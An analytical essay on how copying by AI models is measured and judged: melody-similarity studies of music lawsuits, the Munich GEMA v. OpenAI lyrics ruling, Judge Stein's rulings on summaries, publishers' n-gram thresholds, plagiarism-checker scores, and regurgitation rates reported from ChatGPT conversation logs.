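Savage, Cronin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Music Copyright Infringement*, borrowed a method that biologists use to align DNA sequences. Their program transposes two melodies to the same key, ignores rhythm and finds the best alignment, with gaps where necessary. It then calculates

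percent melodic identity = 100 × identical notes / average length of the two melodies

Suppose two melodies of 18 and 22 notes have 12 identical notes after alignment. Their average length is 20 notes, so the score is 12/20, or 60%.

The researchers applied this to 20 pairs of songs from past lawsuits. Courts had found no infringement in 11 of the 13 pairs that scored below 50%, and infringement in five of the seven that scored above it. The score thus agreed with 16 of the 20 verdicts (80%), only three more than a program that always answered "no infringement" would have matched (65%).

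Savage and colleagues attribute the four disagreements to factors other than melody. In one case, the songs had similar lyrics. In another, *Selle v. Gibb*, the melodies were very close, but the plaintiff could not prove that the Bee Gees had had access to his song. The Bee Gees won, although a melody score alone would have suggested infringement.

*Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases* (Yuan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) tested both listeners and software on cases from 1915 to 2018 in seven jurisdictions, mostly the United States. Courts had found infringement in 18 of the 40. The researchers prepared the disputed passages in three forms: the full recording, the melody alone on a piano, and the written lyrics. Of the 51 participants, 28 heard the full recordings and 23 judged the melodies and lyrics. All were given instructions like those that juries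 receive, then asked how similar each pair was and whether the second song infringed the first.

The researchers also ran the melodic-identity program and Musly, which compares the overall sound of recordings. The table shows their results alongside those of Savage and colleagues and of a smaller study by Yuan's team, *Perceptual vs. automated judgements of music copyright infringement* (2020). The last column shows what a program would score by always choosing the more common verdict.

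| Study | Method | Agreed with verdict | Always the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage and colleagues, 20 cases | Melodic identity | 16 (80%) | 13 (65%) |
| Yuan's team in 2020, 17 cases | Melodic identity | 12 (71%) | 9 (53%) |
| | Overall sound | 12 (71%) | 9 (53%) |
| Yuan and colleagues, 40 cases | Melodic identity | 30 (75%) | 22 (55%) |
| | Overall sound | 27 (68%) | 22 (55%) |
| | Listeners' average rating, full recordings | 33 (83%) | 22 (55%) |

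Melody scores and verdicts therefore disagreed in 20% to 29% of cases. In the 40-case study, the score missed four infringing songs and flagged six non-infringing ones. It would probably do somewhat worse on new cases, because the study chose the cut-off, 44.6% identical notes, to fit the same cases it used to measure accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues expected people to match the courts best when they heard only the melody, since judges have traditionally given melody the most weight. People did so with the full recordings instead, and the researchers conclude that human ratings beat the software. The margin was three cases out of 40, however, and the listeners' ratings, the melody score and the sound score contributed almost equally to a statistical model that combined the predictors.

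The 83% also depends on averaging the ratings of 28 people and then choosing the best cut-off. When the researchers counted how often a listener's own yes or no matched the court's decision, the average was 57.9% for full recordings and 57.5% for melodies, hardly better than always answering "no". Listeners were reluctant to call anything infringement. Their ratings put the cases in a useful order, but they were poor at choosing the cut-off for infringement. Juries have to make that choice too, though they do so together and after hearing the experts.

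Most of the listeners were native speakers of Chinese with little musical training, while most of the songs were American. Listeners with and without musical experience did about equally well, but the study had too few musicians to show whether training helps.

Another early method took account of how common a melodic pattern is. Yuan and colleagues report that Müllensiefen and Pendzich (2009) compared the steps between successive notes in two songs and weighted them by statistics from 14,063 pop songs. The best version of their program agreed with 18 of the 20 verdicts that Savage and colleagues later used. Two more correct answers are weak evidence of a better method, especially since the researchers tried several versions. But the idea is sound because the weighting resembles how courts set aside common phrases.

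### Where the scores and the courts part ways

The largest disagreement between software and listeners concerned George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord", which a judge found to have copied the Chiffons' "He's So Fine". More than half of the melodies' notes are identical, and the judge called the two the same song with different words. But people who heard the recordings rated their similarity below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, presumably because the arrangements differ so much. Harrison lost even though the judge believed the copying was subconscious, so the precedent would not help a generator's developer who denies any intention to copy.

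Drums can cause the opposite error. Music in an advertisement for the painkiller Celebrex used nearly the same drum pattern and sounds as an earlier recording, but the court dismissed the claim because the pattern was so common that the two makers could have arrived at it independently. A measure of overall sound would flag the pair, and a melody score couldn't be used to check the result because a drum pattern has no melody.

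"Blurred Lines" falls in the middle on every measure. Yuan and colleagues found 45% identical notes in the phrase that the Gaye family's expert had called the song's signature. That is almost exactly their cut-off, but a phrase that short could reach it by chance about one time in five. Savage and colleagues had found substantial similarity in the same phrase but not in the complete melodies. The choice of passage can therefore affect the result as much as the choice of formula.

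The recording that people hear can have a similar effect. In an experiment by Lund (2011), described by Yuan and colleagues, listeners judged the same pairs of melodies differently when the tempo, key or instruments changed. Lawyers in the "Blurred Lines" case argued over whether the jury could hear Gaye's recording or only a version based on the sheet music he had registered. The Munich case was about compositions, but the judges heard full recordings, and some of Suno's outputs imitated the production style of the originals. The notation in the judgment guards against this influence, at least for the melodies.

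None of these studies shows how accurate a melody score would be on clear cases, because clear cases rarely reach a verdict. Defendants who have obviously copied tend to settle, often without admitting anything, as Ed Sheeran did with HaloSongs, and plaintiffs with hopeless claims tend to give up. The 40-case collection includes one exception, involving two Japanese songs with identical melodies, whose publisher apologised and dismissed the songwriter. In the 2020 study, listeners were almost always right about pairs of songs chosen at random, but matched the courts in only 50% to 60% of the disputed pairs. Copying a whole verse should be easier to detect than the copying alleged in disputes that end in a judgment, so the 75% figure may understate how well melody scores would catch a generator that does this.

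The 75% accuracy may overstate how well similarity measures work on short or common phrases. Yuan and colleagues left out disputes over sampling and over whether the plaintiff's material was original enough to protect. *Are computers really better at judging copyright infringement cases than humans?*, a musicologist's article on Musicologize, objects to this omission and argues that a melody stripped of its harmony loses much of its value as evidence. "Dark Horse" depended on whether the plaintiffs owned the shared notes, so the 75% accuracy does not apply to disputes like it.

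## Written text in court and in plagiarism checking

On 11 November 2025, less than nine months before it ruled on Suno's melodies, Munich Regional Court I decided GEMA's lawsuit against two companies in the OpenAI group over nine German song lyrics. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the court found copyright infringement in both the models' weights and ChatGPT's answers. Because some of the answers mixed a few correct lines with invented ones, the court had to decide how much of a work must remain in an output for it to infringe copyright.

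### Questions that gave nothing away

GEMA's lawyers gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o the title of each song and asked for the lyrics, who wrote them, the chorus, and then the first and second verses. The chatbot did not search the web, so the text had to come from the models' weights. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics of all nine songs.

OpenAI objected that the lawyers had repeated their prompts. The lawyers had also told customised versions of the chatbot to act as an expert who knows every lyric and can reproduce it correctly. The judges rejected the objection because the questions supplied none of the words. That criterion is sensible, because an instruction to recite accurately may make a model more likely to attempt the lyrics but cannot supply them.

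To show that users can provoke such outputs, OpenAI submitted a riddle of 13 tasks, each with a one-word answer. One asked for the surname of Manuel, Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup, and another for 6 times 6. Together, the answers formed lines from the choruses of two of the songs. The judges thought the example helped GEMA, because it showed how much a user has to put in to get such lines from a model that doesn't already hold them. The compression test described earlier supports the same conclusion, since the riddle is many times longer than its 13-word answer, whereas a few short questions produced about 75 consecutive words of Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken".

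The judges ruled out coincidence because of the lyrics' length and complexity, and cited Cooper and Grimmelmann in support. They did not calculate a probability or set a minimum length. The shortest passage has only 15 words, in four lines that all begin with the same word, so its length alone is weak evidence against coincidence. But the model wrote those lines when asked for that song, which would be unlikely if it had not learned them.

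In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court accepted a comparison of lyrics and outputs as proof when the training data are known. It noted that researchers otherwise examine how certain a model is of the words it produces. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, describes the ruling too broadly in writing that the comparison was sufficient even without knowledge of the training data.

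### A correct chorus among invented verses

For five of the nine songs, the outputs contained so much of the original that the judges had no doubt. The outputs for the other four were less complete.

| Song | What the output reproduced | Words | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Männer" | First four lines of the first verse | 15 | Invented text around them |
| "36 Grad" | Chorus | 25 | Invented first verse |
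| "Es schneit" | Chorus, three times | 34 | Invented verses, different punctuation, one word spelled three ways |
| "Über den Wolken" | First verse and chorus | about 75 | Invented text around them |

The judges asked whether at least one original element of the lyric was still recognisable in the output and disregarded the overall impression, as they later did with Suno's melodies. If one was, the invented lines did not help OpenAI. *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, by the law firm CMS, likewise explains that the additions did not make the lyrics unrecognisable.

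This rule can change whether an output counts as a copy. Suppose an output of 150 words contains the 15 correct words of "Männer". Because 10% of the output matches, a developer who counts a copy only when more than half of an output matches would call it original. Under the Munich test, the other 135 words don't affect the result.

The result also depends on the unit of text being scored. GEMA's lawyers first asked for the chorus of "36 Grad", which the model reproduced word for word, and then for the first verse, which it made up. Scored separately, the chorus is a perfect match and the verse is a complete miss. The judges treated both answers as a single output and found the song recognisable.

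The judges asked whether each of the four passages was original enough to be protected by itself, so the 15 words are not a threshold. An exact copy of 15 words from a railway timetable would fail this test. In "Männer" the judges pointed to the parallel lines and to the contrast between outward strength and inner fragility. In "36 Grad" they noted, among other things, the rhymes and a reversal of the saying that life is hard. They relied on a 2009 ruling by the EU Court of Justice that single words are not creations, but that an author can be original in choosing, ordering and combining them.

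All four of these passages would meet the five-word minimum in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, described earlier, but none would meet the 100-word minimum that Ahmed and colleagues designed for models whose training data is undisclosed. In the Munich case, nobody disputed that the works were in the training data, so a much shorter match was enough.

How much copied text matters in court depends on the legal question. In the American case *Kadrey v. Meta* (June 2025), an expert using prompts designed to extract text could not get any Llama model to output more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the judge concluded that nobody could use Llama to read those books. He was considering whether the model's output could replace them in the market, and a 50-word excerpt does not replace a novel. A court deciding whether those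 50 words contained an original passage might well have found that they did.

The judges' view of the altered lyrics also led them to reject part of GEMA's case. GEMA had argued that ChatGPT harmed the songwriters by crediting them with garbled texts. The judges answered that false attribution means crediting someone with another person's work, and these outputs were still versions of the songwriters' own lyrics. Two of the outputs named the bands that perform the songs instead of the songwriters.

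### From part of a lyric to all of it

The court made a broader claim about the models' weights than about their outputs, stating that the models had taken in the lyrics completely. For "Männer", the outputs at issue support this for only four lines. GEMA argued that the models held every lyric in full and that randomness in decoding had caused the errors in the outputs. OpenAI denied that its models store training data at all.

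Rerunning the prompts with greedy decoding, which has no random element and is available through OpenAI's programming interface, could have helped to decide the point. If the correct verses had then appeared, they would have strongly supported GEMA's explanation. If the invented verses had remained, the models probably held only part of the text in a form that those prompts could retrieve. The legal difference may be small, because the court's order covers the lyrics "in whole or in part".

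A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled differently on an image generator in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. It held that the model was not an infringing copy because its weights had never contained a copy of the works. As Taylor Wessing points out, Getty had not shown that the model had memorized any of its pictures, so the two courts considered different evidence as well as different law.

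### The appeal and the case in Luxembourg

The Munich judgment is not final. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, an entry in the law firm Hogan Lovells's case tracker, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The appeal was still open when the Suno ruling came out on 31 July, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de.

The EU Court of Justice might have provided guidance in its first case on generative AI, but it has not yet ruled. Like Company, a Hungarian website operator, sued Google because the Gemini chatbot had used the company's articles in answers. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, the Court's adviser in the case, delivered an opinion that the judges are free to reject.

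Szpunar recommends that the Court not answer the Hungarian court's questions about training. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), his reasons are that nothing shows Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He discusses training anyway in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (2026), but warns that some of those views are provisional. If the Court follows his recommendation, the Munich appeal judges will have no binding answer on whether a model's weights can be a copy.

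The opinion covers outputs in more detail, though it concerns articles that the chatbot fetched from the web rather than memorized. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that an answer can infringe when it closely follows an article's phrasing and lets readers skip the article, but anyone may use the facts. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *EU Court Advisor Warns Google AI Chatbot May Breach Copyright Rules* (2026), describes the problem as reproducing recognisable portions of articles, which is close to the Munich test.

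### A novel's plot and a newspaper's facts

A summary can also copy without repeating any phrasing. Judge Sidney Stein in New York is handling lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. On 27 October 2025 he refused to dismiss the authors' claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their books. His examples included a detailed summary of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel.

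Stein found that the summary conveyed the feel of the novel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original", according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's account of the ruling, *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. He had earlier ruled that summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the articles, because the summaries restated material that copyright does not protect and differed in style, tone, length and sentence structure.

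Stein applied what New York courts call the "more discerning observer" test. Smith, in *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim*, explains that this test compares only the elements that copyright protects, including how an author has selected and arranged them. Copyright protects an invented plot but not the events in a news report.

No overlap score makes that distinction. Two invented examples show why.

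- **News:** "The council voted on Tuesday to close the Elm Street bridge after engineers found cracks in two piers." Summary: "Engineers found cracks in two piers, so the Elm Street bridge will close."
- **Novel:** "Marta took the lamp down to the cellar, where her brother had been counting the dead since spring." Summary: "A woman finds her brother beneath the house, where he has kept a tally of corpses for months."

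| Measure | News summary | Novel summary |
|---|---|---|
| Longest shared run | 6 words | 2 words |
| Three-word overlap | 6 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Jaccard, single words | 11/19 = 0.58 | 4/29 = 0.14 |

The news summary scores higher than the novel summary on every measure, though it takes only facts, while the novel summary takes plot the author made up. Taking one sentence of plot is unlikely to infringe, but a summary that took that much from every chapter might. No threshold could flag the novel summary without also flagging the news summary.

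Embeddings would not solve this problem, because a good summary of either text should have a vector close to the original's. Counting shared events, as CopyBench does for novels, would detect the borrowed plot, but it would also count the vote, the cracks and the closure. To separate the two cases, someone has to know which parts of the reference the author invented. A tester could mark each reference as fiction or fact beforehand, but many works are both. The authors suing OpenAI include non-fiction writers, whose books contain facts that anyone may repeat, in an arrangement that may be the writer's own.

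Stein decided only that a reasonable jury could find the two outputs substantially similar, and he left open whether fair use would excuse them. The rulings therefore do not establish that the summary infringes, although Smith describes both outputs as infringing.

### Rules for finding an article in a stored archive

The news publishers have proposed numerical rules in the same litigation, but for a different question. In September 2026, the New York Times and four other groups of plaintiffs asked Stein to rule on parts of the case without a trial. To win on copying, they have to show which of their millions of articles are in the defendants' stored collections. According to PPC Land, a trade publication that reported on the brief, they ask for such a ruling only for articles that pass these tests:

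| Publisher | An article counts if |
|---|---|
| The Times and the Daily News group | at least 80% of its three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy, and the two share a run of 16 words |
| Ziff Davis, first tier | at least 95% of its words are contained in the copy |
| Ziff Davis, second tier | at least 80% are contained in the copy, and single-word Jaccard similarity is above 50% |

The 80% rule measures n-gram overlap, with the article as the reference and the stored text in place of a model's output. A 500-word article has 498 three-word sequences, and changing one isolated word breaks three of them. The article still passes after 33 such changes, with 399 sequences left (80.1%), and fails after 34. But if those 33 changes were spread evenly, the unbroken runs would be only about 14 words long and the article would fail the 16-word condition. In practice, a copy with a few heavily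 edited passages is therefore more likely to pass than one with light edits throughout.

The Jaccard condition in the second Ziff Davis tier keeps a long page from matching an article just because the page contains many words. Suppose an article uses 200 different words and a stored page contains 160 of them, or 80%. If the page has 220 different words, the Jaccard similarity is 160/260, or 62%, and the article meets the condition. If the page has 3,000 different words, the similarity is 160/3,040, or 5%, and the article fails it. The first tier, as PPC Land describes it, has no such protection.

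Before comparing texts, the Times and the Daily News group remove quoted material and everything that is not a letter. Removing quotations makes sense because two newspapers can print the same speech. Removing digits could cause false matches between routine items that differ mainly in their numbers. In its brief, OpenAI describes several works as thinly protected, including sports results from 1941 and a list of Colorado snow totals. Two such lists from different days might look nearly the same without their figures.

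Claims over articles that fail the rules still go to a jury. Strict thresholds suit the publishers because missing a real copy at this stage only delays the decision, while a false match could undermine the request.

These thresholds would be a poor test for copying in ChatGPT's answers. An answer that repeated 300 words of a 1,500-word article would contain only about 20% of the article's three-word sequences, far below the threshold, although the copying would be obvious. The 15 words from "Männer" would be one word short of the required run. How often real answers repeat articles is measured separately.

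### Similarity reports in universities and journals

Universities and journals check far more text for copying than courts do, mostly with software that searches for matching strings. Many universities use Turnitin. Many publishers use iThenticate, from the same company, through a service run by Crossref, the organisation that registers identifiers for scholarly articles. The software compares a submission with web pages, published articles and, at many universities, earlier student papers. It marks the matching passages, links them to sources and gives a percentage:

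similarity = words in the submission that match any source / words in the submission

Plagiarism checkers divide the amount of matching text by the length of the new text, whereas the publishers' rules divide by the length of the older one. A student who copies a complete 300-word article into an otherwise original 3,000-word essay therefore gets a score of 10%, even though the essay contains the whole article.

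A plagiarism checker's similarity score also depends on its settings, which let teachers and editors exclude quotations, reference lists and short matches. Suppose 840 words of a 3,000-word essay match some source: 300 in the reference list, 240 in quotations, 120 in stock phrases and 180 in a paragraph copied without credit. The score is 28%. Excluding the first three groups, but still dividing by 3,000 words, lowers it to 6%, which is the plagiarized paragraph. Another essay might score 28% without containing a copied paragraph.

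Turnitin's guidance for teachers explains that the software finds text that matches a database but does not check for plagiarism. A properly quoted and cited passage will match, so a person has to open the report and look at each match.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, takes a similar approach. In its flowchart for suspected plagiarism in a submitted manuscript, COPE tells editors to judge the degree of copying and gives no percentage. Unattributed use of large portions of text or data is clear plagiarism, while copying only short phrases is minor, for instance when the author is writing in a second language. When authors reuse their own sentences, COPE also advises editors to consider where the overlap occurs. Repeated wording in a methods section, where there may be few ways to describe a procedure, is less serious than repeated results.

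Editors and teachers check for plagiarism, which is a failure to give credit, while judges in copyright cases decide whether copying was unlawful. A citation can prevent plagiarism but doesn't necessarily excuse copyright infringement, and copying a poem that is out of copyright is still plagiarism if the poet isn't credited. The same matched passage can therefore be acceptable to an editor and unlawful in court, or the other way round.

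A low percentage of matching text is weak evidence of originality. The 15 words from "Männer" would make up 0.5% of a 3,000-word essay, and a filter on short matches could remove them. Plagiarism checkers can also miss ideas copied in new words, as Turnitin did in Gupta and Pruthi's study.

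## Counting copies in real conversations

Extraction tests don't show how often a model copies in ordinary use. Measuring that requires records of real conversations, which companies rarely share. The largest public count comes from the New York lawsuits by authors and news publishers, in which a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations.

According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024 and exclude temporary chats, deleted chats and chats by Enterprise customers. Experts searched them for passages from the plaintiffs' works. On 4 September 2026 OpenAI reported the results in two briefs that ask Judge Stein to decide without a trial. Both are titled *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), one filed in the publishers' cases and the other in the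 authors' case. This section gives the publishers' and authors' own results as OpenAI reports them.

| Whose expert | Searched for | Cases | Conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | News articles | 24 | 20 million | 0.00012% |
| The Times and the Daily News group | Their articles | not stated | not stated | 0.00011% |
| Ziff Davis | Its articles | not stated | not stated | 0.00002% |
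| Center for Investigative Reporting | Its articles | not stated | not stated | 0.000008% |
| The Intercept | Its articles | not stated | not stated | 0.000002% |
| OpenAI | 212 books | 14 | 20 million | 0.00007% |
| The authors | Their books | 31 | 108 million | 0.00003% |

Twenty-four cases in 20 million conversations is a rate of 1.2 per million. If the sample is random, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.8 and 1.8 per million. The publishers, suing together as News Plaintiffs (2026), write that OpenAI has put tens of billions of consumer chats into compressed storage. Even at 1.2 per million, ten billion chats would contain about 12,000 copied passages from the publishers' articles.

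### What each rate is counted over

The five news rates probably don't share a denominator. One case in 20 million conversations is 0.000005%, so the Intercept's lower rate of 0.000002% can't come from those 20 million alone. Two cases in 108 million would round to it, and 108 million is the sum of the 20 million conversations and two other OpenAI collections, of 78 million and 10 million, that the publishers describe in their July motion.

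The 0.00011% rate for the Times and the Daily News group fits a total of 20 million conversations better than 108 million. Over 20 million, it would be 22 cases, close to the 24 that OpenAI's expert found. Over 108 million, it would be about 119, but OpenAI counts only 68 alleged cases in all the opening expert reports.

In the authors' lawsuit, OpenAI's expert searched 95 million outputs. OpenAI calculated its reported rate by dividing the 14 cases by the number of conversations. A conversation usually contains several outputs, so dividing by outputs instead would have given 0.000015%, about a fifth of the reported rate.

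The number of works in the search also affects the rate. According to PPC Land, the publishers claim more than 10.8 million articles, so OpenAI's expert found one case per 450,000 articles. For the 212 books, he or a colleague found one per 15. Even if a typical book has 200 times as many words as an article, the books turned up about 150 times as often per word. This comparison is rough because the book count includes near-verbatim matches and the news count does not. But it fits the completion tests, in which models mostly reproduced text that appeared repeatedly in their training data. Many of the books are bestsellers, while two thirds of the Times articles date from before 1981.

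The counts also cover only these plaintiffs' works. Nobody in these studies searched the conversations for song lyrics, other newspapers or other novelists' books, so 1.2 per million is not the rate at which ChatGPT copied from its training data as a whole.

The rates are also low because most conversations have nothing to do with news. In November 2025 OpenAI (2025) told the court that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the 20 million chats were unrelated to their claims about outputs. If so, at most 2,000 were related, and 24 cases would be at least 1.2% of those, or at least 10,000 times the published rate. The publishers dispute this. In a letter to the magistrate judge, News Plaintiffs (2025) had already denied making the concession, and at that stage the publishers had not received the sample. Neither of OpenAI's briefs reports how often ChatGPT copies when somebody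 asks about a publisher's articles, which is the rate a publisher would want to know.

### What counted as a case

Neither brief defines what counts as regurgitation in the logs. For the news counts, OpenAI says only "verbatim regurgitation" and cites numbered paragraphs of a separate statement of facts. In the authors' case, OpenAI describes regurgitation as a model writing the next few sentences of a memorized passage word for word when someone prompts it with the start. That describes a completion test, but not how an expert picked out copies among millions of chats, how long a match had to be, or whether quotations counted.

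The minimum length could greatly change the count. Of the 14 book passages, 12 had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. Under the usual 50-token rule (about 37 words), only two would count, and the rate would fall from 0.00007% to 0.00001%. Under the 100-word minimum that Ahmed and colleagues used for whole books, only one would count. A minimum shorter than the expert's would have raised the total by an unknown amount.

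OpenAI gives the longest news passages as 29 and 43 words. These lengths appear in separate entries in the statement of facts, one directly after the entry for the Center for Investigative Reporting and the other directly after the one for Ziff Davis. They may apply only to those publishers, in which case OpenAI has not stated the longest passage from the Times.

OpenAI writes that none of the 14 passages was more than 0.017% of a book, which is hard to believe. The 122-word passage would have to come from a book of about 718,000 words, more than twice the length of *A Game of Thrones*. The passages were a tiny part of any full-length novel, but unless one of the 212 works is exceptionally long, either the percentage or the passage length must be wrong.

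Some of the matches may not be memorized text. OpenAI's expert reviewed the 68 alleged news cases and concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. OpenAI uses this to argue that ChatGPT did not hide where the text came from. The source could have been obvious because the user named the article or pasted it into the chat. If the user pasted it, the copying isn't evidence that the model memorized it, as the Wikipedia test on OLMo 2 demonstrated. A match may also come from a speech that the article quotes and the model learned elsewhere. The publishers remove quotations before matching articles with stored training text, but OpenAI doesn't state whether its expert did so when searching the chats.

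OpenAI says that when ChatGPT browses the web, it limits how many words from any one source can appear in its answer. If the 24 cases include answers based on fetched articles, that limit could be one reason the passages are short. The brief doesn't separate those answers from the rest.

### A filter that removes exact matches

The outputs in ChatGPT's logs reflect the whole product, including everything OpenAI did to prevent copying. OpenAI says it removes repeated passages from its training data, adjusts training to discourage memorization, trains models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and filters outputs as the model generates them.

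The output filter is a Bloom filter, a compact way to check whether something belongs to a large set. It converts each text sequence in the set into several positions in a long row of bits and switches those bits on. To check a new sequence, it calculates that sequence's positions the same way. If any of those bits is off, the sequence is certainly not in the set. If all are on, it probably is, though other sequences may have switched on the same bits. OpenAI filled the filter with sequences that its internal tests had found especially prone to regurgitation.

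A filter of this kind checks only for exact matches, so a passage with one changed word can get through. A count of verbatim passages after filtering is likely to be low, because the filter has removed the cases that are easiest to find. In CopyBench, a similar filter missed looser copying. OpenAI's news figure counts only verbatim cases, so it doesn't measure how many near-copies got through.

The logs also cannot show how much effect the filter had, because a single rate for two years hides any change in how often users saw copied articles between early 2023 and late 2024. The publishers discuss the filter in their motion too, but much of what they wrote about how OpenAI used it after the Times sued is redacted.

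### When experts asked for the text

Both sides also prompted the models directly. The results look inconsistent until each is matched with its denominator.

| Study | Prompts or outputs | Result | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, prompts about 710 random articles | more than 68,000 outputs | 0 cases | outputs |
| OpenAI's expert, adversarial prompts for 19 articles | more than 9,400 prompts | 2.3% on average | text of the 19 articles |
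| Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | more than 250 million prompts | under 2.6% | articles |
| The same experts | the same prompts | under 4.4% on average | text of the articles that yielded anything |
| The authors' expert | more than 5.3 million prompts | longest run 1,899 words, or 0.62% | words of one book |

Zero cases in 68,000 outputs is much weaker evidence that copying is rare than 24 cases in 20 million conversations. When a test finds nothing in n independent tries, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. For 68,000 outputs, that limit is 0.0044%, about 37 times the logged rate. If ChatGPT had copied at exactly the logged rate during this test, the expected number of cases would have been 0.08, and the expert would have had a 92% chance of finding none.

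The outputs were not really independent either. The expert obtained about 96 answers for each article, and a model that has not memorized an article will fail to reproduce it in all of them. If we count articles instead of answers, the upper limit is 3/710, or 0.42%. That limit would still allow the same prompts to draw text from about 45,000 of the 10.8 million articles. The study does show that asking ChatGPT about a randomly chosen article will seldom produce a passage from it.

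The adversarial study tried about 495 prompts per article, and its average of 2.3% could mean that ChatGPT reproduced 2.3% of each of the 19 articles, or 44% of one article and nothing of the other 18. The first outcome would be 23 words of a 1,000-word article and might include stock phrases. A publisher would regard the second as much more serious. The expert also took one article from each of 19 outlets, so the Times, with about six million articles in the case, counted no more than the smallest outlet.

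The publishers' experts used far more prompts, non-public versions of the models, and settings that the ordinary chatbot doesn't offer. They extracted some text from 2.6% of the articles, and on average 4.4% of the text of those articles. To compare this with a share of all the text, we have to multiply the two percentages, which gives 0.11% if the articles are of similar length. But 2.6% of six million articles would still be about 157,000 articles. OpenAI stresses the small percentages and calls the prompting extreme. It also compares the 4.4% with the 16% of a book that plaintiffs' experts extracted in the Google Books case, which Google won. But an average over many short articles is weak evidence of whether some of them came back nearly whole.

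The authors' expert mostly gave the models passages from the books and asked them to continue. His longest result was 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*, or six to seven printed pages. The 0.62% is the length of that run divided by the length of the book. It may understate how much of the book the model could reproduce, because other passages may have come back separately, as parts of the first Harry Potter novel did with GPT-4.1.

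The logged rate and the prompted rates can both be accurate. A model may hold passages from 2.6% of the articles while only one user in hundreds of thousands ever enters a prompt that produces one. Which rate matters depends on the legal question. The law professor Matthew Sag, who supports neither side in the case, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that courts should judge whether training is transformative by a model's outputs under realistic conditions. The logs are better evidence of those outputs than 250 million engineered prompts, but they are poor evidence of whether the weights contain a copy, the question that decided part of the Munich cases.

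The counts from the logs also don't measure the harm the authors mainly complain about. In their *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the Class Plaintiffs argue that OpenAI's models let people produce competing books in minutes and so flood the market. A new thriller with no copied sentences could compete with their books without adding to any of the counts above.

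### The dispute over the sample

The publishers dispute both the sample and the conclusion OpenAI draws from it. At different stages they had asked for 1.4 billion and 120 million logs, and they settled for 20 million after OpenAI told the court that it could not readily search its stored chats. In July 2026 they asked the court to penalise OpenAI for how it had handled the evidence. They argue that an OpenAI employee's testimony showed the company could search chats all along and had assembled a collection of 78 million by June 2023. A lawyer for the Times told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that OpenAI had lied to the publishers, the public and the court.

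Some of their objections concern missing chats. News Plaintiffs write that OpenAI destroyed nearly all logs from its programming interface and billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or chosen not to save. This would make the measured rate too low if copying was more common in the missing chats than in the surviving ones. If a third of all chats were missing and copying was ten times as common in them, the true rate would be 4.8 per million instead of 1.2. That is four times the measured rate, but copying would still be rare. The actual share of missing chats is redacted, and nobody knows how common copying was in them.

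OpenAI also replaced some of the chats that the publishers had selected for the sample, more than a million because it had since deleted the originals and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers put the total at 10% of the sample, though the itemised numbers come to about 9%. The replacements could not have changed the rate much unless the lost chats were very unusual. To double the count from 24 to 48, two million lost chats would have had to contain about 24 more cases than their replacements. That is 12 more per million, ten times the rate in the sample.

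The redactions could matter more, because they affect chats throughout the sample. OpenAI delivered the first version in December 2025, after an automated tool had made 19 billion redactions to protect users' privacy. The magistrate judge called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, but the publishers object that many remain, including in their own names and web domains, and that these hamper their searches.

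Exact-match searches are especially sensitive to redaction. Suppose ChatGPT reproduced 29 words of an article, and the tool removed the 15th word because it was a name. The longest matching run would drop to 14 words, and a search with a 20-word minimum would miss the passage. A search that tolerated small edits would still find it. OpenAI doesn't state how its expert treated redacted words, so nobody outside the case can tell how many passages the count missed for this reason.

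The publishers' remaining objection is that the sample contains too few chats in which ChatGPT fetched web pages. That would lead to an undercount of articles copied from the live web, but it has little bearing on memorization. The other collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats, can't fill the gap because they contain no browsing. They do provide a partial check on the rest, though not an independent one, because OpenAI assembled them too. Across all 108 million conversations, the experts alleged 68 cases in their opening reports, or 0.63 per million, about half the rate in the sample.

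In their motion, the publishers describe an internal OpenAI effort called Project Giraffe, which began in May 2022 and built tools to search training data and chats. OpenAI ran evaluations with these tools in 2023 and 2024. The public version of the motion also redacts what the searches looked for and what they found, so outsiders cannot compare them with the expert's 24 cases, which may be the most useful comparison.

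OpenAI denies wrongdoing. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), the company accuses the publishers of looking for an "end run around proving their case" and says it spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars supplying evidence. Mealey's reports in *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) that OpenAI considers the disputed steps routine in heavily contested cases. Earlier in the dispute, OpenAI told the court that the 78 million chats came from the same pool that the sample represents.

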